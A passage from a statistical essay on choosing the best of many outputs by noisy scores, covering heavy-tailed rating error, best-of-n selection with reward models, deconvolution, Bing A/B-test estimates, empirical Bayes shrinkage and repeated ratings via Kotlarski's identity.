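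Selection may not work even if both parts are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value V is standard normal and error X is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, but zero otherwise. Both tails are light, but the average true value of outputs scoring above t tends to zero as t grows, because nearly all very high scores come from mediocre outputs with large errors. They suspect that error and true value are also dependent in some way in practice, because earlier experiments found that true quality falls when a system optimises hard against a small reward model. Independent light-tailed error would not produce that fall.

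### Using the scores to set the selection rule

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, let the scores determine how strictly to select. Their method estimates a tail for each prompt separately and then chooses between an aggressive rule and a cautious one. It first rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, converts each score s to 1/(1 − s), and computes the Hill estimate from the K largest converted values:

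κ = (1/K) · [ln((1 − s_(K+1)) / (1 − s₁)) + … + ln((1 − s_(K+1)) / (1 − s_K))],

where s₁ is the highest score.

The conversion takes the reciprocal of a score's distance from the maximum of 1, so a score of 0.9 becomes 10 and a score of 0.99 becomes 100. It rests on the assumption that the share of outputs within a distance g of the maximum is about g^(1/κ). The share within 0.01 of the maximum is then 0.01 percent for κ = 0.5, 1 percent for κ = 1, and about 40 percent for κ = 5.

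Hsu and colleagues call a tail heavy when κ is large, meaning that many outputs score close to the maximum. The converted values follow a power law, but the scores themselves are bounded, with a shape parameter ξ equal to −κ. A "heavy" prompt in *Best-of-Tails* therefore has a strongly negative ξ, which in the usual terminology is very far from a power law. If anything, a large κ means that the top outputs are nearly tied, not that a few are far better than the rest.

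The estimate then sets a parameter q between 1 and 2:

q = 1 + κ / (κ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is normally the median κ across prompts. Finally, the method draws one of the n outputs at random, with probabilities proportional to

[1 + (q − 1) · s/λ]^(1/(q − 1)),

where a smaller λ makes selection stricter. As q approaches 1, the weight becomes e^(s/λ), which strongly favours the highest scores. At q = 2 it is 1 + s/λ, which grows only linearly.

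Suppose the five highest scores for a prompt are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. With K = 4, κ is about 0.81. Using κ₀ = 0.1, as Hsu and colleagues did in one experiment, gives q = 1.89. If λ is 0.1, the top output is about 1.3 times as likely to be chosen as the fifth, compared with 7.4 times under the exponential rule.

They are cautious when κ is large because of an upper bound on the loss of true value. When many outputs score near the maximum, the bound for the exponential rule contains a penalty that grows like 1/λ² as selection becomes stricter, while the linear rule's penalty stays bounded. When high scores are rare, the two penalties agree to leading order and the exponential rule gains slightly more. Both penalties are multiplied by the typical size of the rating error, which the method does not estimate.

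Hsu and colleagues tested the method on 1,319 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, 512 competition problems from MATH, and about 200 college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, all with checkable answers. They combined three language models with four reward models and varied n from 1 to 1,024, drawing from 4,096 stored answers per question and averaging over 10 trials. They also tested it on 805 open-ended prompts from AlpacaFarm, using another reward model's scores in place of true value.

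In the accuracy curves, ordinary best-of-n typically improved at first and then lost accuracy as n grew, while the purely linear rule stopped improving early. The benefit of the adaptive method varied considerably between settings. It did better than both for Mistral-7B on MATH, but roughly matched best-of-n for Llama-3-3B on MMLU and the linear rule for Gemma-2-2B on GSM8K. Each of these results is for one particular reward model.

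These results show that the shape of the scores can help to set a selection rule, but not that κ measures the rating error. A prompt may have many scores near the maximum because the task is easy and most answers are excellent, or because the reward model gives high scores to anything fluent. The method computes the same κ and the same q in both cases. In the easy case this does little harm, because strict selection gains little when outputs are nearly tied. A serious mistake is more likely at small κ, where the method selects strictly on a few rare high scores that may be errors.

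The estimate is also fragile. At n = 1,024, Hsu and colleagues use the top 32 scores, which gives a relative standard error of about 18 percent. They warn of high variance when n is below 50 and of misleading estimates when the scores have several peaks. The result also depends on the assumed maximum. If the highest score is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.55, the log-ratio is 0.118. Doubling the assumed maximum halves both scores and reduces the log-ratio to 0.035, though comparing each prompt with the median prompt partly corrects for this.

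### Correct and incorrect answers as two score distributions

Yano and colleagues study problems whose answers are either correct or incorrect, so V takes only two values. They treat the scores of correct and incorrect answers as two separate distributions. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer beats every incorrect one. The framework doesn't require error to be independent of value, so errors can spread more widely on incorrect answers than on correct ones.

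Suppose both distributions are normal. Write m_c and s_c for the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct answers, and m_w and s_w for those of incorrect answers. At small n the means matter most. At large n the standard deviations matter most, because the highest score in each group grows roughly like the mean plus the standard deviation times √(2 ln n). If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect answers spread more widely, best-of-n improves at first and then deteriorates. The two maxima meet where

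m_c + s_c · √(2 ln n) = m_w + s_w · √(2 ln n),

and solving for n gives the turning point

n* = exp[(m_c − m_w)² / (2 · (s_w − s_c)²)].

Yano and colleagues report the means and variances of several reward models' scores. The table shows the formula's results for three of these models, scoring Llama 3 8B's answers to GSM8K problems.

| Reward model | Difference of means | Standard deviation, correct | Standard deviation, incorrect | n* |
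|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMO | 1.2 | 0.70 | 1.18 | 22 |
| Skywork, Qwen 1.7B | 3.1 | 1.38 | 2.30 | 280 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 5.3 | 4.69 | 5.29 | about 8 × 10^16 |

For RAMO, incorrect answers should begin to win after about 22 draws. Incorrect answers also have the wider spread for the Skywork model built on Llama, but the turning point is too remote to matter in practice. The exponential makes n* very sensitive to its inputs. For the 1.7B model, reducing the difference between the standard deviations by 10 percent would raise n* from 280 to about 1,000, and increasing it by 10 percent would lower n* to about 100.

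The formula is also a leading-order approximation that assumes normal tails. Yano and colleagues tested that assumption on MATH problems answered by Pythia 12B. For the Skywork model built on Qwen 8B, a normal distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test for 41 percent of the correct-answer distributions but only 8.6 percent of the incorrect-answer ones. The poor fit for incorrect answers matters more, because their upper tail determines when selection goes wrong.

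Using the formula requires knowing which answers are correct. To avoid needing these labels, Yano and colleagues fit a mixture of two normal distributions to all the scores for a prompt and assume that the component with the higher mean contains the correct answers. After at least 32 draws, their procedure stops sampling if the lower-mean component has the wider spread and the estimated n* is no larger than the number of draws so far. It then returns the highest-scoring answer.

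They checked the assumption against the known answers. Correct answers did not have the higher mean score in 11 percent of cases. The dangerous combination, in which incorrect answers have the higher mean and correct answers have the wider spread, occurred in only 1.4 percent. In those cases, the procedure may stop sampling even though more samples would eventually help. If the procedure acts only when the means differ by at least 1 point, the share of dangerous cases falls to 0.4 percent, but the share in which stopping can help also falls, from 71 to 57 percent.

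The early-stopping procedure saves computation but prevents only part of the accuracy loss from excessive sampling. With a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI and a budget of 8,192 answers, it used 32 percent fewer samples and raised overall accuracy slightly, from 34.3 to 35.0 percent. Among the problems where best-of-n deteriorates, accuracy was 19.0 percent at 32 answers. With the full budget, it fell to 5.7 percent without early stopping and 11.6 percent with it, so the procedure prevented a little under half of the loss. With the 1.7B Skywork model, early stopping barely changed overall accuracy.

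### The exchange argument

The most basic objection to this view is a short proof. Let F and G be any two distributions. If true value follows F and an independent error follows G, the score is the sum of one draw from each. If true value instead follows G and the error follows F, the score is still the sum of one draw from each, so its distribution is the same.

Every statistic computed from the scores therefore has the same distribution in both situations, including Hill estimates, peaks-over-threshold fits, mean-excess plots and any future test. Suppose F has a power-law tail and G is normal. A test that returns "heavy-tailed error" 90 percent of the time when the error is heavy-tailed will also return it 90 percent of the time when the error is normal and the value is heavy-tailed. More data doesn't help, because an analyst with a billion scores would know the distribution of U almost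 perfectly and still couldn't tell whether the value or the error has the heavy tail.

The two situations call for opposite decisions, as in the earlier example with tail indices of 4 and 2. An evaluator who sees a heavy-tailed score distribution knows that the stakes are high, but not whether to select strictly.

The conclusion that light-tailed scores have light-tailed parts still holds despite this objection, because swapping two light-tailed distributions leaves both parts light-tailed. It requires the parts to be independent and the score to be in the same unit as true value. Even then, the scores alone don't determine how much true value selection gains. Suppose the scores follow a standard normal distribution and are the sum of two independent normals, V and X. Outputs that score 3 then exceed the mean true value by an average of 3 times V's share of the variance, which is 2.7 if that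 share is 90 percent and 0.3 if it is 10 percent.

*Best-of-Tails* avoids the objection because its method does not depend on which part of the score is heavy-tailed. It treats identical scores the same way whatever produced them, and relies on a bound that takes the typical size of the error as given. If the reward model made no errors, always taking the highest score would be best, but the method would still apply the cautious rule to prompts with a large κ. Its success in the experiments depends on how the errors of those four reward models happened to behave.

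For the mixture fit, the exchange means swapping labels. Two normal components fit the scores equally well whether the higher one contains the correct answers or the incorrect ones. With RAMO's values, the usual labels imply that accuracy tends to 0 as n grows, while the opposite labels imply that it tends to 1, because the wider component then contains the correct answers. Yano and colleagues choose between the labels by assuming that correct answers score higher on average, and their evidence for this comes from checked answers. The assumption is reasonable for maths problems on which someone has tested the reward model. An evaluator of research proposals cannot make a similar check until people carry some of them out.

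Other assumptions can also determine whether a heavy tail comes from value or error, as long as they treat the two differently. Suppose an evaluator knows that errors are independent of value and symmetric around zero, and that no proposal can waste more than a few hours. A heavy-tailed error would then produce extremely low scores as often as extremely high ones. If the scores have a heavy upper tail and a light lower tail, the heavy tail must come from V. The evaluator can compare the two tails using the scores, but needs outside knowledge of how it makes mistakes to know that the error is symmetric.

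## The view that a model of the noise can be subtracted

The exchange argument does not apply when an evaluator knows the whole distribution of the rating error, not just that it is symmetric, because swapping true value and error would contradict that knowledge. The evaluator can then use deconvolution to recover the distribution of true value across outputs, and from it calculate the expected true value of an output with any given score.

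### Dividing out the error

The method uses characteristic functions. The characteristic function of V is the average of e^(itV), where i is the square root of −1 and t is any real number, which behaves like a frequency. Every distribution has one, including those with an infinite mean, and no two distributions share the same one. If V and X are independent, the average of e^(it(V + X)) splits into a product:

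φ_U(t) = φ_V(t) · φ_X(t).

The evaluator can estimate φ_U by averaging e^(itU) over the observed scores. If they know the error's distribution, they also know φ_X, and dividing gives φ_V(t) = φ_U(t) / φ_X(t). An inverse Fourier transform then gives the distribution of true value. Suppose the scores and the error are both normal with mean 0, and their variances are 5 and 4. Then φ_V(t) = e^(−5t²/2) / e^(−4t²/2) = e^(−t²/2), so true value is standard normal. If the scores had variance 3 instead, the quotient would be e^(t²/2). A characteristic function can't exceed 1, so the evaluator would know that the noise model was wrong.

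With a finite sample, the division becomes unreliable at high frequencies. The estimate of φ_U from n scores has a random error of about 1/√n at every t. For normal noise with standard deviation σ, dividing by φ_X multiplies that error by e^(σ²t²/2). At t = √(ln n) / σ, the magnified error reaches 1 and obscures any signal in the data. The evaluator therefore can't recover details of the distribution of V that are much finer than σ / √(ln n). That limit is 0.38σ with 1,000 scores and 0.27σ with a million. Reducing it to 0.19σ would take a trillion scores.

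*Estimation of Distribution Functions, Their Jumps and Interval Probabilities Under Measurement Error* (Mynbaev, Martins-Filho and Brown, 2026) proves convergence for estimators of this kind. Its estimators multiply the quotient by a factor that suppresses high frequencies, and the proof assumes that φ_X is never zero. Under normal noise, the smoothing width can shrink only at a logarithmic rate. The rate can be much faster when the error distribution is less smooth. For Laplace noise with the same standard deviation, the calculation above gives 0.13σ with 1,000 scores and 0.02σ with a million.

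The loss of fine detail matters less for the upper tail. A tail's heaviness depends on the characteristic function near t = 0, where φ_X is close to 1 and dividing by it changes little. If V has a power-law tail and the error is normal, U has the same tail index as V. The tail is hard to estimate because it contains few observations. The standard non-parametric maximum-likelihood estimate of the distribution of V is discrete, with no more points than there are scores, so it has no tail beyond its largest point.

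Practitioners therefore usually assume a parametric family for V, such as a shifted and rescaled Student-t distribution, which has only three unknown parameters. A thousand or so scores can be enough to estimate them. But the family's formula, rather than the data, then determines the shape of the tail beyond the largest observations.

### Product ideas at Bing

The closest precedent is *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020), which estimates the distribution of the quality of engineers' ideas for improving Microsoft's search engine, Bing. It uses data from A/B tests, in which a company shows a changed version of a product to randomly chosen users and compares them with a control group. An earlier draft, *A/B Testing* (2018), contains detailed estimates.

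The true value V of an idea, which nobody observes, is the percentage change it would cause in a measure of performance if Bing adopted it. The test gives a measured change U, which differs from V by an error X that comes from chance differences between the two groups of users. The main measure was the session success rate, the proportion of queries on which users found what they were looking for. Practitioners valued a 1 percent improvement in this rate at hundreds of millions of dollars.

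Azevedo and colleagues analysed 1,466 tests with an average of about 19 million users each. The error in such a test is a difference between two averages over a large number of people, so it is nearly normal by the central limit theorem. The error's standard deviation, which averaged 0.029 percent, is calculated from the variation between users. Because the noise's shape and size are both known, φ_V can be found by division. They note that without a known error distribution, they would need additional data or restrictions to identify the distribution of V.

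The measured changes had a standard deviation of 0.063 percent and an interquartile range of 0.036 percent, whereas a normal distribution with the same standard deviation would have an interquartile range of 0.085 percent. Most ideas had almost no effect, but a few had large effects. The largest measured gain was 1.525 percent, which is more than 15 times the largest standard error in the data, so normally distributed noise can't explain it.

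They assumed that V = M + s·T, where T has a Student-t distribution with α degrees of freedom, so the tail index of V is α. For each test, the likelihood of the measured change is the normal noise density, with that test's own standard error, averaged over the distribution of V. Maximising the combined likelihood gave an α of 1.15 for session success, and 1.22, 0.84 and 1.32 for three other short-run measures. All four estimates imply that true value has infinite variance, and the estimate of 0.84 also implies an infinite mean.

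Azevedo and colleagues show their 95% intervals only in a chart, but the Hill standard error gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. They used 30 tail observations for a preliminary plot, and with that many, an α of 1.15 would have a 95% interval from about 0.85 to 1.8. The fitted model uses all 1,466 tests, so it can be more precise if the Student-t family is right.

The estimates for two long-run measures of engagement were 4.0 and 3.8, but these contain little information because the measured changes varied about as much as they would from noise alone. That leaves almost no variation in true value from which to estimate a tail.

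For session success, subtracting the noise hardly changed the tail estimate. The 30 largest measured changes already gave a slope of 1.29 before any correction. The noise model instead gave a reason to attribute the tail to the ideas rather than to the errors. That attribution fails if some errors are not normally distributed, and Azevedo and colleagues warn of this. Faulty experiments are common on such platforms. For example, redirecting users to the new version of a page makes it load more slowly, which biases the test against it. A few large faults among ordinary ideas would look like a heavy tail of quality.

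They therefore removed tests with any sign of trouble, such as missing data or a suspicious difference in size between the two groups. Very large real effects do occur at Bing. *Introduction and Motivation*, a book chapter on online experiments, describes a simple change to the display of ads that was worth over $100 million a year. Bing runs more than 10,000 experiments a year, but a simple change produces a gain that large only once every few years.

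### When many small tests beat a few large ones

Bing has a limited number of users, so it must choose between testing a few ideas precisely and many ideas roughly. Azevedo and colleagues show that the choice depends on whether α is above or below 3. Their theorem covers tests with few users, and it assumes that the average idea is slightly harmful and that V has power-law tails on both sides.

They explain the number 3 with a heuristic argument. Suppose a firm runs tests with n users each and adopts only ideas that score 5 standard errors above the mean. It will almost certainly find every idea whose true value is 7 standard errors above the mean. The standard error is σ/√n, where σ now describes the variation for a single user, so the expected gain per test is proportional to

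∫ v · v^(−(α+1)) dv from 7σ/√n to ∞,

which is proportional to n^((α−1)/2). Doubling the users in a test more than doubles its value if α is above 3 and less than doubles it if α is below 3.

If the firm spreads a fixed number of users over I ideas, the total gain is proportional to I^((3−α)/2). Testing twice as many ideas, with half as many users each, raises the total by 41 percent when α = 2 and halves it when α = 5. Testing more ideas helps when α is low because enormous successes then account for most of the value, and a small sample is enough to detect them.

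The approximation works well for Bing. With α = 1.15, it implies that 20 percent more ideas would raise the total gain by 18.4 percent, and Azevedo and colleagues calculate 18.49 percent from the full fitted model. Both calculations assume that the additional ideas would be as good as those Bing already tests. The approximation also implies that a test with 1 million users captures 80 percent of the value of a test with 20 million, while Azevedo and colleagues find 75 percent. *The inequality of A/B testing*, a marketing newsletter, quotes a later version of their study in which the gain from 20 percent more ideas is 17.05 percent and the top 2 percent of ideas account for 74.8 percent of past gains.

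Running a few large tests is not always best when α is above 3. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) considers a case with 250 million users and a plentiful supply of ideas that cost nothing to test. Even with normally distributed quality, the best policy there was to run several orders of magnitude more tests than is current practice. With that many users, even tests that each get a small share of them are large enough to have diminishing returns, so the theorem for small tests doesn't apply.

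An evaluator of AI outputs faces a similar choice between rating many outputs once each and rating a few many times. The Bing result would apply most directly if each rating had an independent normal error and the evaluator could use every good output. Best-of-n selection keeps only one output, which makes rare large successes even more important.

### How much of a high score to believe

Once the evaluator has an estimate of the distribution of V, Bayes' rule gives the expected true value behind each score. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes estimation, because the prior distribution comes from the scores of the other outputs. If V is normal with mean M and variance s², and the error is normal with variance σ², then

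E[V | U = u] = M + [s² / (s² + σ²)] · (u − M).

Every score keeps the same fraction of its distance from the mean, and that fraction is V's share of the variance, as in the earlier example of two normals.

A heavy-tailed prior behaves very differently, as Tweedie's formula shows. For normal error of constant size,

E[V | U = u] = u + σ² · (d/du) ln m(u),

where m is the density of the scores. The formula applies to any distribution of V. If the density of the scores falls like u^(−(α+1)), as it does for a power-law V, the correction is −(α + 1)·σ²/u. It shrinks towards zero as the score rises, so extreme scores are almost entirely believable.

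In *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) compare a Student-t prior with a normal prior, using parameters close to the Bing estimates. The Student-t prior has an α of 1.309 and a scale of 0.0030 percent. The normal prior has a standard deviation of 0.0182 percent and roughly matches the mean and variance in the Bing data. The standard error is 0.0224 percent, which is typical for a test with 20 million users. The first two entries in the last column of the table follow from cut-offs reported in the paper, and the remaining expected gains come from the formulas above.

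| Measured gain (%) | In standard errors | Expected true gain, normal prior (%) | Expected true gain, Student-t prior (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.054 | 2.4 | 0.021 | 0.010 |
| 0.081 | 3.6 | 0.031 | 0.050 |
| 0.150 | 6.7 | 0.059 | 0.142 |

The normal prior keeps about 40 percent of every measured gain, while the Student-t prior keeps less than 20 percent of the smallest gain and about 95 percent of the largest. Under the Student-t prior, typical ideas have tiny effects, so a gain of 2.4 standard errors most likely comes from an ordinary idea that got lucky in its test, even though the gain is statistically significant by the usual standard. A gain of 6.7 standard errors is far too large to be luck, and the prior allows for real effects of that size.

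Others use the same model. Analysts at eBay have fitted a Student-t prior to the company's tests, and *Overcoming the winner's curse* simulates tests at Amazon using a Student-t prior and normal noise of known size.

If the error is normal with the same variance for every output, the expected true value always rises with the score, so shrinkage never changes which output best-of-n selection keeps. It does change how much value the evaluator should expect from that output, and therefore whether drawing more outputs is worthwhile.

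Correcting for noise can change the ranking when the size of the noise differs between outputs. In a 2023 forum post, *How much do you believe your results*, Eric Neyman imagines trials of 2,000 health interventions whose true quality is standard normal. The noise is also normal, with a standard deviation of 1 in half of the trials and 3 in the other half. The best raw results nearly all come from the noisier trials. However, an intervention's expected true quality is 50 percent of its measured result in the less noisy trials and 10 percent in the noisier ones. After this correction, the ten most promising interventions almost certainly all come from the less noisy trials.

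### Whether rating errors are normal

The argument for normal noise at Bing is that each error is an average over millions of users. When one evaluator scores one research proposal, there is no such averaging. The error may come from a misread table or a confident false claim that the evaluator failed to check, and no theorem implies that such errors are normally distributed.

Even the average of a moderately large sample may not be close to normally distributed. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined a test statistic for the number of videos published by users of an online platform. With 100 users in one group and 1,000 in the other, its distribution was visibly not normal. Presumably a few people publish far more videos than the rest, and one of them can dominate the average of a group of 100.

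Careful scientific measurements are a harder test of the assumption, because scientists report how large they believe their errors to be. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and comparisons between laboratories. For every pair of measurements of the same quantity, he divided the difference by the combined reported uncertainty. If the errors were normal and their reported sizes correct, this ratio would exceed 5 for about one pair in 1.7 million. It exceeded 5 for 2.0 percent of pairs in medicine, 2.4 percent in particle physics, 3.3 percent in nuclear physics and 12 percent in the comparisons between laboratories.

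Student-t distributions fitted these differences by far the best, often with tails almost as heavy as a Cauchy distribution's, for which α is 1. Bailey attributes the outliers to mistakes and to influences nobody had thought of. At one particle collider, for instance, leakage currents from a nearby electric railway disturbed the magnets for years before anyone noticed. The laboratories in the comparisons did not know each other's results or the expected answer, so a preference for surprising findings can't explain their disagreements.

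Neyman gives a general reason to expect this pattern. Suppose every error is normal, but the analyst doesn't know its standard deviation. An extreme result is then evidence of large noise as well as high quality. Without labels showing which half of the 2,000 trials is noisier, expected quality rises to about 0.64 at a result of 2.5, falls to about 0.52 at 4.5, and then rises again. Expected quality is lower at 4.5 than at 2.5 because a result of 4.5 almost certainly came from a noisy trial.

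In a more realistic version, the standard deviation of the noise follows a log-normal distribution, so there is no upper limit on how noisy a trial might be. Expected quality then peaks at 0.57, for a result of about 2.8, and falls for all higher results. Since 0.57 is about the 72nd percentile, no result would justify expecting a place in the top quarter. This is the catastrophic case in the theorems of Kwa and colleagues, because normal errors whose size varies log-normally have a heavier tail than a normal true value. With only two possible noise levels, the error tail remains light, which is why the first curve eventually turns upwards.

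A commenter on the post objected that the central limit theorem should make experimental noise normal, and that normal noise hardly matters for an intervention 10 standard deviations better than the mean. Neyman replied that he was describing the analyst's uncertainty about the standard error. The objection is right for an experiment like Bing's, where analysts can estimate each test's standard error from millions of users. It is much weaker for a single rating, which comes with no such estimate.

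Varying noise also connects this argument with Bailey's findings. Normal errors follow a Student-t distribution when their variances differ from case to case in a particular way. Raters could easily produce something similar if they judge most outputs carefully but only skim a few.

A small share of careless ratings can make large errors much more common than a normal distribution with the same variance would imply. Suppose 95 percent of errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the other 5 percent are normal with a standard deviation of 5. The overall variance is 0.95 · 1 + 0.05 · 25 = 2.2, so an evaluator who knew only the variance would assume a single normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.48. Under that assumption, the probability of an error above 6 is about 0.000026, but the true probability is about 0.0058, which is 220 times as large. Among 1,000 outputs,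 the evaluator should expect about six such errors but would assume that there were almost certainly none.

Deconvolution with the wrong noise model would attribute these errors to true value. Suppose true value is standard normal and an output scores 8. That score almost always contains one of the wide errors, and the output's expected true value is only 8/26, or about 0.3. An analyst who assumed normal noise with a variance of 2.2, and explained the outliers by giving V a Student-t distribution with α = 3, would expect a true value of about 7. The heavy-tailed prior keeps the estimate close to the score, which was appropriate for the real successes at Bing but is wrong here because most of the score is error.

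Checking the noise model against a small sample may not reveal the problem. Even if the evaluator knew 100 of the errors exactly, there would be about a 31 percent chance that none exceeded 6 in either direction. Averaging many independent measurements of each output would bring the evaluator closer to Bing's position. This is feasible for the running time of a generated program, which the evaluator can measure on thousands of inputs, but not for a proposal that one expert has read once. For outputs like the proposal, the evaluator has to estimate the error distribution from other data, such as second ratings of the same outputs.

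## The view that rating the same outputs again separates value from error

An evaluator who doesn't know how rating errors are distributed can ask new raters to score the same outputs again. A valuable output should score highly both times, but a second rater is unlikely to repeat the first rater's large mistake. The evaluator mixes the highest-scoring outputs with some ordinary ones, gives them to raters who don't know the first scores or why the outputs were chosen, and compares each output's two scores. For 1,000 proposals, this might take 50 or 100 extra ratings.

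### What happens to the second score as the first grows

Write the two scores as U₁ = V + X₁ and U₂ = V + X₂, where V, X₁ and X₂ are independent and the second error averages zero. Among outputs with a first score of u,

E[U₂ | U₁ = u] = E[V | U₁ = u] + E[X₂] = E[V | U₁ = u].

Outputs chosen for their high first scores tend to have positive errors in those scores, but the choice does not affect the errors in their second scores. The average second score is therefore an unbiased estimate of the chosen outputs' average true value, for distributions of any shape with finite means.

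If true value has a heavier tail than the error, outputs with very high first scores get second scores that are almost as high on average. For example, if true value V has a power-law tail with α = 3 and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, Tweedie's formula implies that outputs with a first score of 20 average about 19.8 on the second rating. The gap shrinks as the first score rises.

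If the error's tail is heavy enough for catastrophic Goodhart, the second score falls back to the average for all outputs. If the error's tail is only slightly heavier than true value's, the average second score can be misleading. In the earlier example with tail indices of 3 for value and 2.5 for error, rare successes keep the average high among outputs scoring above 10,000, but an evaluator who re-rated 50 of those outputs would have about a 60 percent chance of finding no successes.

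If value and error are both normal, the second score's distance from the mean is on average a constant fraction of the first score's. This fraction, which psychologists call the reliability of the ratings, is V's share of the score variance, as in the earlier formula for normal shrinkage. It also equals the correlation between the two scores, so the evaluator can estimate it without knowing the variance of value or error.

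### When both tails are equally heavy

Suppose P(V > t) = t^(−2) for t ≥ 1 and P(X > t) = 0.25 · t^(−2) for t ≥ 0.5. Both tails have an index of 2, but large errors are only a quarter as common as large values. (The errors are all positive and average 1, which doesn't affect the argument.) The sum approximation gives P(U > t) ≈ 1.25 · t^(−2), so 1/1.25, or 80 percent, of extreme scores come from a large V.

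Of the outputs with a first score of about 100, roughly 80 percent have a true value near 100, and their second scores are also near 100. The other 20 percent are ordinary outputs that the first rater badly overrated, and their second scores are typically 2 or 3. Integration shows that only about 1 in 400 of these outputs has a true value between 20 and 80. The two groups are much less distinct at lower scores, where about 17 percent of outputs with a first score of 10 have a true value between 2 and 8.

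The average second score in this example is about 80 percent of the first. If value and error were both normally distributed, with a reliability of 0.8, the fraction would be the same, but the second scores would form a single group around the average. The average alone doesn't show whether every score fell by a fifth or one in five fell to nearly zero.

A scatter plot with each output's first score on the horizontal axis and its second on the vertical axis can distinguish valuable outputs from overrated ones. Valuable outputs lie along the diagonal and overrated ones along the bottom. If value and error are both normally distributed, the points form a tilted ellipse. Logarithmic axes help when the scores are positive and cover a wide range.

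The proportion of points that stay high has a standard name in extreme-value statistics. Let q₁(p) and q₂(p) be the scores that a fraction p of outputs fall below on the first and second rating. The tail-dependence coefficient of the two raters is

χ = lim P(U₂ > q₂(p) | U₁ > q₁(p)) as p → 1.

In the example, both scores can exceed a high t if V exceeds t or if both errors do. The probability that both errors exceed t is about 0.06 · t^(−4), which is negligible. So χ is t^(−2) / (1.25 · t^(−2)) = 0.8, the same as the share of extreme scores that come from value. This equality holds generally for power laws with independent errors.

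| Tails of value and error | Second scores of outputs with very high first scores | χ |
|---|---|---|
| Value heavier | Close to the first scores | 1 |
| Error heavier | Mostly ordinary | 0 |
| Equal tail indices | Two groups, one high and one ordinary | Between 0 and 1 |
| Both normal | One group, at a constant fraction of the first scores | 0 |

For normal distributions, χ is zero even when the raters agree well, because their agreement falls slowly to zero in the far tail. With a correlation of 0.8, about 38 percent of the first rater's top 1 percent are also in the second rater's top 1 percent. For the top 0.01 percent, the overlap is about 19 percent. In the power-law example, the overlap is 73 percent for the top 1 percent and 79 percent for the top 0.01 percent. A plot of the overlap against p is therefore more informative than any single value.

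Financial analysts use this plot to study crashes. *Crashing Together, Rallying Apart* (2026) applies it to pairs of cryptocurrencies and reports that a normal model with the same correlations understates how often the whole market falls at once. The plot requires paired scores. *When Marginals Match but Structure Fails* (2026) constructs two joint distributions with the same marginal distributions, but only one has tail dependence. An analyst who examined each rater's scores separately would miss the difference.

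### Kotlarski's identity

A result Kotlarski published in 1967 shows that two ratings per output determine the entire distributions of value and error, not just the share of high scores that are real. It assumes nothing about the shape of either distribution. *Identification of Unobservables in Observations* (2022) gives a simple example with twelve observations. Grouping them by the first measurement and averaging the second within each group recovers the hidden value exactly. Kotlarski's identity extends this idea to cases where the first measurement doesn't sort the observations so neatly.

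The identity uses characteristic functions, as deconvolution with known noise does. Let φ_V and φ₂ be the characteristic functions of V and X₂, and suppose that X₁ averages zero. By independence,

E[U₁ · e^(isU₂)] = E[V · e^(isV)] · φ₂(s),

E[e^(isU₂)] = φ_V(s) · φ₂(s).

Dividing the first line by the second removes φ₂, the only term that involves the second error. What remains, multiplied by i, is the derivative of ln φ_V(s). Integrating from 0 to t gives

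φ_V(t) = exp( ∫₀ᵗ i · E[U₁ · e^(isU₂)] / E[e^(isU₂)] ds ).

Everything on the right-hand side is an average of observed scores. Dividing either score's characteristic function by φ_V then gives the distribution of that rater's error.

Suppose the two scores are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 5 each, and covariance 1. The ratio inside the integral is then i·s, so φ_V(t) = e^(−t²/2). This means true value is standard normal and the error in each score has variance 4. In the previous section, the evaluator had to know that error variance in advance. The exchange argument fails here because V appears in both scores, while each error appears in only one. Swapping the distributions of value and error would change the covariance from 1 to 4.

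*Kotlarski's lemma for dyadic models* (Franguridi and Moon, 2025) gives three conditions: V, X₁ and X₂ are jointly independent, X₁ has a mean of zero, and none of the three characteristic functions equals zero anywhere. The last condition excludes some common distributions, including the uniform. Evdokimov and White (2012) relaxed it to allow zeros in X₁'s characteristic function, provided its derivative is not zero at the same points, and isolated zeros in X₂'s. The formula above also requires V to have a finite mean, so α must be above 1 if V has a power-law tail.

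Independence is the hardest condition to meet. On a scale that ends at 10, raters can underrate a perfect output but can't overrate it, so the error depends on the value. Strict and lenient raters cause a milder problem, which Franguridi and Moon address by modeling each score as the sum of an output effect, a rater effect and a remaining error. If two raters score the same two outputs, we can find the distributions of all three parts by applying Kotlarski's result twice, once to an output's two scores and once to a rater's two scores.

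### Estimating the distributions from two ratings

*On Deconvolution with Repeated Measurements* (Delaigle, Hall and Meister, 2008) takes a simpler approach that assumes symmetric errors. The difference between an output's two scores, U₁ − U₂, equals the difference between their errors, X₁ − X₂, because the true value cancels. If the errors are symmetric around zero and have the same distribution, the characteristic function of this difference is the square of the error's characteristic function, φ_X. The evaluator therefore averages cos(t · (U₁ − U₂)) over all outputs, takes the square root, and uses the result in place of a known φ_X.

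Delaigle and colleagues prove that estimating the error distribution from repeated ratings can work as well, to a first approximation, as knowing it. The main condition is that the density of V is smoother than that of the error by more than half a derivative. When the errors are normal, deconvolution converges so slowly that estimating the error distribution adds almost no inaccuracy.

They also compared two ratings per output with four. In theory, the estimate's accuracy depends, to a first approximation, only on the total number of scores. In 500 simulated samples from a two-peaked distribution with Laplace errors, the median squared error with 200 scores was 0.0141 for 100 outputs rated twice and 0.0156 for 50 outputs rated four times. Two ratings per output also did better with normal errors. An evaluator with a fixed number of ratings will therefore usually do better to rate more outputs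 twice than fewer outputs many times.

The symmetry assumption is risky when the concern is overrating. If the errors had a heavy upper tail and a light lower one, X₁ − X₂ would still be symmetric, with two heavy tails. The method would then attribute half of the large disagreements to underrating. *A Tail-Geometric Approach to Kotlarski's Lemma with Order Statistics* (Luo, 2026) points out that different error distributions can produce the same distribution of differences, so the evaluator also needs the scores themselves.

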